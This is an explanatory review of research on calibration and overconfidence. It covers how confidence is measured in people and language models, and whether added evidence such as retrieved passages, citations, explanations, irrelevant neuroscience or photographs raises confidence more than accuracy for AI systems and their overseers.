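# Does added supporting evidence make AI systems and their human overseers overconfident?

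## Confidence, accuracy and what added evidence should do

Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy. A person who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets seventy of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Psychologists have measured overconfidence in people for more than sixty years, and computer scientists now measure it in language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots. Some of this research examines the effect of added evidence. A doctor who reads a longer case file usually becomes more confident in the diagnosis, but the diagnosis does not necessarily become more accurate. A 1965 study of clinical psychologists tested whether accuracy improves too.

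A chatbot's answer now often comes with reasons, citations or quoted passages, and the model that wrote it may have received documents beforehand. All of this is added evidence, meaning anything supplied to support an answer beyond the answer itself. The overseer who decides whether the answer is acceptable may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's output. If added evidence makes overseers more confident without making them better at spotting errors, it weakens oversight.

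### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Confidence is the probability that a person or model gives to an answer being correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow the simplest comparison of the two from psychology:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence.

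Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defined it over the long run, so that 80% of the statements someone holds with 80% confidence should prove true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. Giving 70% to one claim that turns out false doesn't show that someone is poorly calibrated, but giving 70% to each of 10,000 unrelated claims, of which only 25 are true, does.

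Ten invented answers, grouped by confidence, are enough to work through the usual measures.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +20 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| All ten: 72% on average | 10 | 6 | 60% | +12 points |

The person behind these answers is overconfident by 12 points overall but underconfident at the 40% level, a mixture that Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also describes for AI models. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by ignoring the sign:

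ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here m runs over the groups, nₘ is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. The table gives 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 16 points, where zero would be perfect. Because ECE drops the sign of each gap, it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *V-ECE* (2026) measures the overconfident and underconfident parts separately. In the table these are 14 points and 2 points. Their sum is the ECE and their difference is the overconfidence. A rise in ECE after evidence is added therefore doesn't by itself show that anybody became overconfident.

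The Brier score is the squared error of each answer's confidence, (confidence − outcome)², averaged over all answers. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score for weather forecasts. His version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions it is twice the version above. Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their confidence. Someone who is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 after saying 70%, and 0.30 after saying 100%.

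The ten answers score 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 available to anyone who says 50% every time. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to take such a score apart:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance depends only on accuracy and is largest when accuracy is 50%. The calibration term is similar to ECE but uses squared gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the confidence groups. For the table, the Brier score is 0.240 + 0.027 − 0.015 = 0.252. A worse Brier score can come from lower accuracy, poorer calibration or weaker resolution, and it is impossible to tell which from the total alone.

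Resolution is one measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Most AI researchers use another measure, the area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guesswork gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUC is (11 + 4)/24, or 0.63.

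Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, say a good confidence score needs both calibration (confidence matches accuracy) and discrimination (correct answers get higher confidence than errors), because neither guarantees the other. Fleming and Lau give the example of a test-taker who gets 60% of answers right and reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every error. Average confidence is 86%, 26 points too high, but anyone who knew the pattern could identify every mistake.

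Researchers cannot calculate overconfidence or calibration error from trust ratings, which are readers' scores for how believable an answer is. As Fleming and Lau observe, a confidence rating of "4" means little outside its own experiment, while researchers can check a stated probability of 0.7 against the share of answers that prove correct.

Even with sound measures, comparing confidence and accuracy before and after adding evidence can mislead. Confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard questions and to turn into underconfidence on easy ones. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation of this "hard–easy effect" is a statistical artefact. Evidence that makes questions easier may therefore narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy without making anyone better at judging what they know. Tests built on a single case can mislead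 for a different reason. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argued that a coherent judge who gets no feedback should expect to be calibrated only on events that the judge regards as independent. Twenty questions about one patient are hardly independent, since one mistake about the patient can make many answers wrong.

### Reading a language model's confidence

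Researchers measure people's confidence by asking them about it, and they can do the same with a language model by instructing it to give a number along with its answer. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. The model generates such a number the same way it generates any other text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats it as one noisy observation.

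Token probabilities are a more direct measure of a model's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token before picking one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues used these probabilities in two ways. For questions with options A to D, they took the probabilities of the four letters and rescaled them to sum to 1. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Outsiders cannot always obtain these probabilities for commercial models.

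The remaining common method is to sample several answers to the same question and see how often they agree. If eight samples out of ten match, confidence is 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that "twelve" and "a dozen" count as one answer. Agreement suggests that the model's answer is stable, but the model can still give the same wrong answer in all ten samples.

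The same label can refer to different measures of confidence. "Self-consistency" usually means agreement between samples, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the most common answer. Anyone who reports that evidence made a model more confident therefore has to specify which measure increased.

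Oversight also involves the reader's confidence, which is their estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate how this can differ from the model's confidence with a made-up case in which the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.46 and a person who reads its explanation gives that option 0.95.

### Three claims that pass for one

"Evidence makes people overconfident" can mean that the gap between their average confidence and accuracy grows, that their confidence in wrong answers grows, or that they get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Any of these can happen without the other two. The invented figures below use one confidence level for all correct answers and one for all wrong answers.

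| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before added evidence | 50% | 62% | 58% | 60% | 10 points | 1 |
| Only the gap grows | 55% | 98% | 58% | 80% | 25 points | 1 |
| Only confidence in wrong answers grows | 75% | 84% | 68% | 80% | 5 points | 1 |
| Only discrimination shrinks | 50% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 8 points | 0.5 |

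Suppose an overseer accepts any answer given with more than 60% confidence. Before the evidence arrives, the overseer accepts every correct answer and rejects every error. The evidence then raises accuracy from 50% to 55% and average confidence from 60% to 80%. The gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 10 points to 25, but more answers are right and the overseer still rejects every error.

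If accuracy rises to 75% and confidence in wrong answers rises to 68%, the gap halves. That would look like progress in most write-ups, but the overseer now accepts every answer, including the 25 in every hundred that are wrong. Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance. If all answers instead have 58% confidence, the gap is smaller than it was at the start, but confidence no longer helps the overseer tell right answers from wrong ones. The average gap is often the least informative of these figures for someone whose job is to catch errors.

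### What Bayes' rule permits

Rising confidence is not a fault in itself, because good evidence ought to raise it. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new information, fixes the amount:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of seeing the item if the answer is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong)

In a simple example, a judge starts at even odds (1:1, or 50%) that an answer is right. An item of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up when the answer is right as when it is wrong doubles the odds to 2:1, or 67%. Three such items, each independent of the others, multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which brings them to 8:1, or 89%. A judge who moves from 50% to 89% on that basis has become much more confident and remains calibrated.

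Suppose instead that three web pages make the same point because two of them copied it from the third. Once a reader has seen one page, the other two would match it whether or not the answer is right, so their ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2:1, or 67%. A reader who treats the pages as three independent sources reaches 89% and is overconfident by 22 points.

Selection can do more harm than repetition. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but can choose which ones, and mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The buyer has to estimate how likely the arguer was to find something favourable to mention. If that was equally likely whether the box was empty or held a diamond, the likelihood ratio is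 1 and the buyer should not update.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten independent sources bear on an answer, and each favours it with probability 0.6 if it is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. If one source is drawn at random and favours the answer, the odds that the answer is right double from 1:1 to 2:1. If an adviser instead reads all ten and picks out a favourable one to show, the odds rise only to 1.03:1, because at least one of the ten will favour a wrong answer 97% of the time.

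Now suppose the adviser finds three sources in favour and seven against, but shows only the three. A reader who takes them for a fair sample will be 89% confident, when the full set supports about 14%. Checking the three sources one by one would not expose the problem, because all three are genuine. A reader who knew that the adviser had searched ten sources and would have shown every favourable one could work out that the other seven were against.

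### Retrieved passages, citations and explanations

Retrieval means fetching documents and placing them in a language model's input before it answers. In the formal description that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *NOVA*, a search program takes a question and returns a fixed number of passages from a collection of texts. The model then uses the question and passages to produce an answer with a stated confidence. They sort passages into four kinds. "Gold" passages support the correct answer, "counterfactual" ones support a wrong answer, "relevant" ones share the topic but do not settle the question, and "irrelevant" ones have nothing to do with it. An irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged. Several gold passages should raise it only to the extent that they are independent, and choosing texts for their similarity to the question does not in itself exclude copies.

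A citation supports a statement if the source exists and backs the statement. Valdenegro-Toro counts completely fabricated citations among the familiar failures of language models. A reader who does not open the source has only the citation's presence as evidence. If a system attaches citations to all its answers, right or wrong, the presence of a citation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Explanations are a clear case of the clever arguer's problem. Steyvers and colleagues had the model select its most probable option, then used a second prompt to ask it to explain that option. The same prompt would have produced an explanation for any other choice. *The Bottom Line*, a companion to Yudkowsky's essay about the box, argues that when payment settles a human advocate's conclusion before the argument is written, the argument is evidence only of who paid more. A reader who cannot check an explanation's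 steps learns little from it beyond the answer. An explanation can still be useful to a reader who can check them, since a wrong answer is usually harder to support with correct steps.

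## Psychologists and sports forecasters given more facts

The earliest experiments on added evidence gave people facts that no adviser had selected to persuade them. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published one of the first in 1965, reprinted in a 1982 anthology as *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*. He had noticed that clinical psychologists grow much more confident about a client as they collect case material, and he wanted to know whether their conclusions also become more accurate.

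### One life in four stages

Thirty-two judges read about a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about his behaviour and attitudes and said how likely each answer was to be correct. Each question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right on average.

| Stage | New material | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
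| 2 | Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | School and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | Army service and after | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Reading the whole biography raised the judges' average score by less than half a question out of 25. They expected about eight correct answers at the start and thirteen at the end, when they actually got seven. They also changed fewer answers as they read more, about 13 at the second stage and about 8 at the fourth.

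These averages strongly suggest that the judges became surer of their wrong answers, though they don't show it directly. Even if the judges had been 100% sure of every correct answer at the last stage, their wrong answers would still have had to average 35% confidence to bring the overall figure to 52.8%. At the first stage, the average for all answers was only 33%. So confidence in wrong answers rose, unless the judges started out surer of their errors than of their correct answers. The rise was probably much larger, because it is hard to believe they were certain of everything they got right.

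Oskamp acknowledged that the study used a single case and that accuracy was close to chance. Because all 25 answers concerned the same case, they were not independent. The hard–easy effect may explain the initial 7-point gap, but not its growth to 25 points, since the questions stayed the same. Because accuracy was near chance, it is also unclear whether the biography contained much that could have helped the judges. If it contained little, their mistake was to overestimate how useful it was.

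Only eight of the judges in the study were practising clinical psychologists. The others were psychology students, and the questions did not ask for a diagnosis. Retellings often make the study sound more medical than it was. For example, *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) describes clinicians diagnosing a patient.

### Horse races, football and basketball

Sport offers a cleaner test because every race or game has an undisputed result. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk to finance researchers, described a study then under way in which eight expert handicappers forecast horse races from the horses' records. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most like to have from a list of 88, which included the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse last ran. He then forecast the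 first five finishers in a series of races, starting with his top five variables and revising his forecasts as he received more.

*Additional information*, an online teaching chapter, reports that with five variables the handicappers picked the winner of ten-horse races 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten variables and with forty, but their expected accuracy rose to 24% and then to over 30%.

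In the part of the talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic called the flat average accuracy somewhat misleading. With more information, accuracy fell for three of the eight handicappers, rose for two and stayed about the same for three, but all eight became more confident. Slovic also had them judge races a second time and found that their rankings changed more when they had more information. This inconsistency can cancel out any value the extra variables have.

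Eight people are too few to show that extra information doesn't help handicappers. The design also made it likely that accuracy would stay flat, because each man had put his most useful variables first. The handicappers' increased confidence is harder to excuse, because seeing variables they had themselves ranked as less important raised the accuracy they expected by more than ten points.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies with a similar result. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners of games from team statistics, such as average yards gained, without knowing which colleges were playing. They made a prediction after seeing six statistics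 for each team, and again after every six more, up to thirty. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and confidence from 68% to 79%, so overconfidence grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

Markman says accuracy stayed the same, which is a little too strong. A four-point gain in accuracy would justify over a third of the eleven-point rise in confidence. Tsai and colleagues claim only that confidence increases more than accuracy, which the football figures support.

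In the experiments described so far, the same people answered the same questions several times, so some of the rise in their confidence could have come from repeating their answers. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) compared two groups instead. Both groups predicted the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score, but half the participants also learned the teams' names.

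Knowing the teams' names made basketball fans less accurate in their predictions but more confident, and they believed the names had helped. Fans who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they favoured familiar teams against the odds. In a further experiment with real bets, fans who knew the names earned less money and still believed that the names helped.

This result is stronger than Oskamp's or Slovic's because a true and relevant fact made predictions worse. Familiarity with a team's name can still serve reasonably well when someone has nothing better to go on. Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds (2011), in *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, asked Turkish students who knew very little about English football to predict English matches. The students relied on whether they had heard of the team or its city, and did about as well as English students.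 In the basketball experiments, however, people relied on familiarity in place of a half-time score, which was better evidence.

Details can also make predictions worse when people supply them themselves. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* covers 19 sports experiments with nearly 11,000 people. Thinking about the details of a game before picking a winner led people to give too little weight to the information that best predicted the result.

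### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

One reason is that later facts often repeat earlier ones. A football team that gains many yards usually scores many points, so a forecaster who knows the yards learns little from the points. The forecaster may still count the points as independent support for the same prediction.

People also use fewer facts than they think. Richards Heuer's book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, quoted in *Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012), retells the handicapping study as a warning to intelligence analysts. Heuer argues that a few dominant factors decide most expert judgments, while the experts believe they are combining everything available. A handicapper who relies on five variables but thinks he is using forty will be as confident as if he had used all forty. Klein and O'Brien found in *People use less information than they think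 to make up their minds* (2018) that people look at less evidence before reaching a conclusion than they expect to. That would fit the decline in changed answers in Oskamp's study, where judges may have already made up their minds when they read much of the biography.

Tsai and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that judges don't account for the mental limits that keep them from using additional information well. Markman adds that having more facts gives people more freedom to pick the ones that fit the prediction they have already made.

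Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed a more general account in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme or striking it is) from its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. They argue that people attend mostly to strength, and are therefore overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

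A draft of the paper, part of Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), tests this with a spinning coin. The coin lands on one side three times in five, but nobody knows which side. Sixteen students saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

odds that the coin favours heads = (0.6 / 0.4)^(heads − tails)

Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Three heads and no tails give odds of 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails also differ by three, so they give 77% too, but the students' answers were quite different.

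| Sample | Share of heads (strength) | Spins (weight) | Correct confidence | Students' median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 100% | 3 | 77% | 85% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 80% | 5 | 77% | 80% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 67% | 9 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 59% | 17 | 77% | 60% |

The students were 8 points too confident after seeing three heads in a row, which looks impressive, and 17 points too cautious after seeing ten heads and seven tails, which looks almost even. Across all twelve samples, the share of heads influenced their answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins, though the two should count equally under Bayes' rule.

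The coin experiment is also a reason not to conclude from Oskamp that every added fact inflates confidence. After 19 heads and 14 tails, the correct confidence is 88%, but the median student said 60%. So people were far too unsure when they had a lot of evidence that mildly favoured one side. Griffin and Tversky's account implies that people are overconfident when facts are striking but predict little, as in a detailed life story.

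Another experiment in the draft may come closer to what happened to Oskamp's judges. Fifty students had to decide which of two types of coin had produced a sample, such as nine heads in twelve spins. One type landed heads 60% of the time. When the other type was a fair coin, the students were 75% confident in the 60% type, close to the correct figure of 72%. When the other type landed heads only 25% of the time, they were 80% confident, but the correct figure was 99.8%. They judged how well the sample fitted the answer they had in mind and paid little attention to how badly it fitted the other one.

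The habit made them underconfident in that case, but it makes people overconfident when the evidence fits several answers equally well. For example, a detail from the young man's childhood might fit the option a judge had chosen and the other four equally well.

### When more information helps

Fischhoff and Slovic set out to show that a little training would inflate confidence without improving accuracy, but for some tasks they found the opposite. In *A Little Learning* (1978), one group studied a few examples with the correct answers, while another studied the same examples without them. Both groups then judged new examples, choosing between two options and giving a probability. The tasks were to distinguish American from European handwriting, distinguish malignant from benign ulcers using a list of signs, predict whether share prices would rise or fall, and predict the results of horse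 races.

| Task | Accuracy without answers | Confidence | Gap | Accuracy with answers | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53% | 65% | +11 points | 77% | 75% | −3 points |
| Ulcers | 59% | 60% | +1 point | 76% | 70% | −6 points |
| Share prices | 44% | 67% | +23 points | 49% | 64% | +15 points |
| Horse races | 39% | 65% | +26 points | 42% | 60% | +19 points |

After people studied ten labelled handwriting samples for five minutes, their accuracy rose by 24 points and their confidence by 10, so their overconfidence disappeared. Fischhoff and Slovic had chosen the samples because they believed that nobody could tell them apart. Accuracy improved similarly in the ulcer task, to their "surprise (and chagrin)".

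People learned very little from the answers on share prices and horse races, and both groups remained badly overconfident, but those who had seen the answers were less overconfident than those who had not. These results count against any general rule that added information makes people overconfident.

Much of the difference from Oskamp's study is probably due to the kind of information people received. Labelled examples teach people how the cues relate to the correct answer, which they can apply to new cases. Oskamp's participants instead read more about one man's life, which gave them more cues without teaching them how to interpret those cues.

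People who choose to gather more information may forecast better. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* examined the habit of looking for reasons why one might be wrong. People who did this more tended to collect more information, and those who collected more performed better. This is a correlation, so those who collected more may also have been better at using what they found. The paper's conclusion covers only cases where the available information predicts the outcome.

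Knowing a great deal about a subject doesn't always produce overconfidence either. In the 1990 draft, 111 students predicting public events, such as football results and television ratings, were on average 77% confident and 62% accurate. Another 60 students, predicting how they would answer an opinion poll some months later, were 81% confident and 87% accurate. Griffin and Tversky attribute the difference to the weight of the evidence, since people have far more evidence about themselves than about public events.

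### Confidence with half the arguments missing

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people with about half the facts are less confident than people with all of them, as they should be if confidence depends mainly on the quantity of information. The 1,261 participants, all in the United States, read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side, and weren't told that anything was missing.

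People who read one side of the story and people who read both rated their information equally adequate and felt equally competent to decide. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended a merger, compared with about 23% of those who read only the case against and 55% of those who read both. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 71 among people who read one side and 65 among people who read both.

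The scenario has no known correct answer, so Gehlbach and colleagues could not measure accuracy. But if one of the two options was better, we can still roughly compare the groups' accuracy. If merging was better, 88% of one half-informed group and 23% of the other chose correctly, an average of about 55%. If staying separate was better, the average is about 45%. The fully informed group would have been right 55% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second. Treating the confidence scale as a probability, the half-informed groups were 6 points more confident than the fully informed group, with the same average accuracy.

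Some of the half-informed participants then read the other side's arguments. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, and their recommendations became similar to those of people who had seen everything from the start. The extra information lowered their confidence because it went against what they had concluded. The experiment changed both the balance and the number of arguments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quantity. Gehlbach and colleagues also concede that participants couldn't know what they had missed and may not have cared much about a made-up school. The hypothesis about feeling adequately informed was preregistered, but the confidence comparison was exploratory.

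Patients can make the same mistake about their own treatment. In *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, a survey of 1,446 cancer patients in Europe, 70% felt they had received enough information about their options. Yet about a quarter of those who answered both questions said that they felt adequately informed and that their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. A combination may not have suited some of them, but without that discussion they had little chance of finding out.

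## Irrelevant details and ease of reading

In most of the experiments above, the added facts were relevant to the answer, so a little more confidence was reasonable. Other researchers have added irrelevant material, which by Bayes' rule should not change belief, so any change is easy to recognise as an error. However, few of them asked people for a probability. Most collected true-or-false answers or ratings of how satisfying an explanation was, so they usually measured acceptance rather than overconfidence.

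### Neuroscience in explanations

The best-known study is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues. They described 18 psychological findings and wrote a good and a bad explanation for each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some readers saw versions that also mentioned brain scans and the frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. These details explained nothing further.

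Readers rated each explanation from −3 to +3. The average ratings from 81 novices were:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| Difference | 1.59 | 0.74 |

The irrelevant neuroscience hardly affected the good explanations, but it made the bad ones mildly satisfying. Novices still preferred the good explanations, but by less than half the margin without the neuroscience. Twenty-two students on a cognitive neuroscience course also rated bad explanations higher when the explanations mentioned the brain. Forty-eight experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

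Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people tend to prefer longer explanations. This preference extends to explanations written by AI. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length and neuroscience each separately raise satisfaction. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises further experiments in which people compared two explanations side by side. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without technical jargon.

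*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. The neuroscience therefore did not make either explanation much more appealing, but it narrowed the gap between them from 0.87 to 0.21. The result comes from a single item, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students had taken part, far more than Weisberg's team tested.

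The same researchers then ran an online experiment with all 18 findings and 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. The researchers' statistical model implies that, for someone whose highest qualification was a high-school diploma, adding a sentence about the brain raised ratings about as much as replacing a restatement of the finding with a real explanation. For someone with a science degree, it raised ratings hardly at all, and neuroscientists gave lower ratings to explanations that included it.

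Unlike Weisberg's team, Väth and colleagues found no sign that adding neuroscience raises readers' ratings of bad explanations more than good ones. If it raises both equally, readers can still rank explanations as well as before, but a reader who accepts every explanation rated above a fixed threshold will accept more bad ones.

A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found that the effect on laypeople was mild and varied a lot between studies. It was stronger for how satisfied readers felt, or how well they thought they understood, than for how convincing they found the material or what verdict they reached as mock jurors.

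The added neuroscience may also be relevant in some cases. The science writer Christian Jarrett objected to an extension of this work to popular articles about education, because the added brain findings came from real studies and arguably supported the claims. Readers may therefore have been right to give those articles more credit. The objection is weaker for Weisberg's bad explanations, because adding a brain scan to a restatement does not make it an explanation.

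### Brain images

McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that pictures of brains make research more persuasive. They wrote fictional news articles with deliberately flawed reasoning. One argued that watching television makes people better at doing math because both activate the same part of the brain. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, 156 students each read three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. The students thought the reasoning made more sense when the article had a brain image.

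Larger studies did not confirm this. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) used the original materials in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with McCabe and Castel's data, and concluded that a brain image has little to no influence. Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found negligible effects in three experiments. In one, described by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, people read about a fictional study of obesity and self-control alongside a bar chart, a brain scan or a photo of cookies. The scans made the description more interesting but did not change how readers judged the reasoning.

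Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, argue that even the original result would not have shown that readers were irrational, because a scan can contain information that a simpler graphic leaves out, in which case readers should find it more persuasive. They add that people sometimes cite Weisberg's study as evidence about brain images, although it used no images. Text about the brain does appear to have an effect that pictures lack. In an experiment that Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins describe, irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations seem better, and adding a brain image made no further difference.

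### Photographs and trivial details

Findings about ordinary photographs have replicated better. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, showed students the names of celebrities and asked for quick true-or-false answers. One group judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and another judged "This famous person is dead". Half the names came with a photo of the person at work, such as one of John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, at a podium.

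The photos made people more likely to answer "true" to both claims, mainly when they barely knew the name. A picture of a living person might be weak evidence that the person is alive, but it can't also be evidence that the person is dead. In another experiment, short verbal descriptions of the photos (sex, hair, occupation and so on) worked about as well as the photos, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting photographs. The effect also appeared with trivia, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, shown with a picture of macadamia nuts.

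This is a bias towards saying "true", which can leave overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose half the claims are true, and photos raise the share of "true" answers by four percentage points for true and false claims alike. Accuracy then rises four points on the true claims and falls four points on the false ones, so overall accuracy stays the same, but people believe more false claims.

Four percentage points is a realistic estimate of how much a photo raises the share of claims people judge true. King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, reports six preregistered experiments with about 1,750 people. In the last one, people judged 67% of claims true with a photo and 63% without. Pooling five of the experiments gives an effect of 0.21 standard deviations when people saw the photo while judging the claim, and 0.29 when they had seen the claim and photo together some minutes earlier.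 In this field, 0.2 counts as small. The omitted experiment found no significant effect, so the pooled figures are probably a little high. King-Nyberg knows of no formal meta-analysis of the wider literature and warns that publication bias may have inflated that literature's estimates.

In an experiment King-Nyberg describes, from *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), the effect had faded little when people judged the same claims without photos 48 hours later. The effect also depends on contrast. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues found it when people saw some claims with photos and some without. They did not find it when each person saw only one kind, though that design may have been too weak to detect a small effect. An overseer who sees every answer with the same decoration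 may therefore be less affected by it than these experiments suggest.

Irrelevant details can influence jurors too. In *Trivial persuasion in the courtroom* (1989), Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus gave mock jurors written cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. They varied details such as whether a witness remembered a customer buying Milk Duds and a Diet Pepsi or just "a few store items". Jurors were more likely to think the defendant guilty when the prosecution's testimony was detailed. Some reasoned that a witness who remembers trivia must also have a good memory for the culprit.

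That inference may be wrong. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which witnesses who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately, perhaps because they had been looking at the face. If so, a witness's accurate memory of trivial details should slightly lower a juror's trust in the identification. It is also uncertain whether such details influence jurors, because Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty in four studies.

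### Ease of reading

Photos may work by making a claim easier to picture. Psychologists call how easily someone takes in information "fluency". Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, note that it affects a wide range of judgments, including whether a statement seems true. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) consider it the best-supported explanation of the photo effect. They tested it with price forecasts such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than Rose in three months". King-Nyberg reports that people were more likely to accept the forecast when they saw a photo of the first item, and less likely when they saw a photo of the second, which makes the claim harder to follow.

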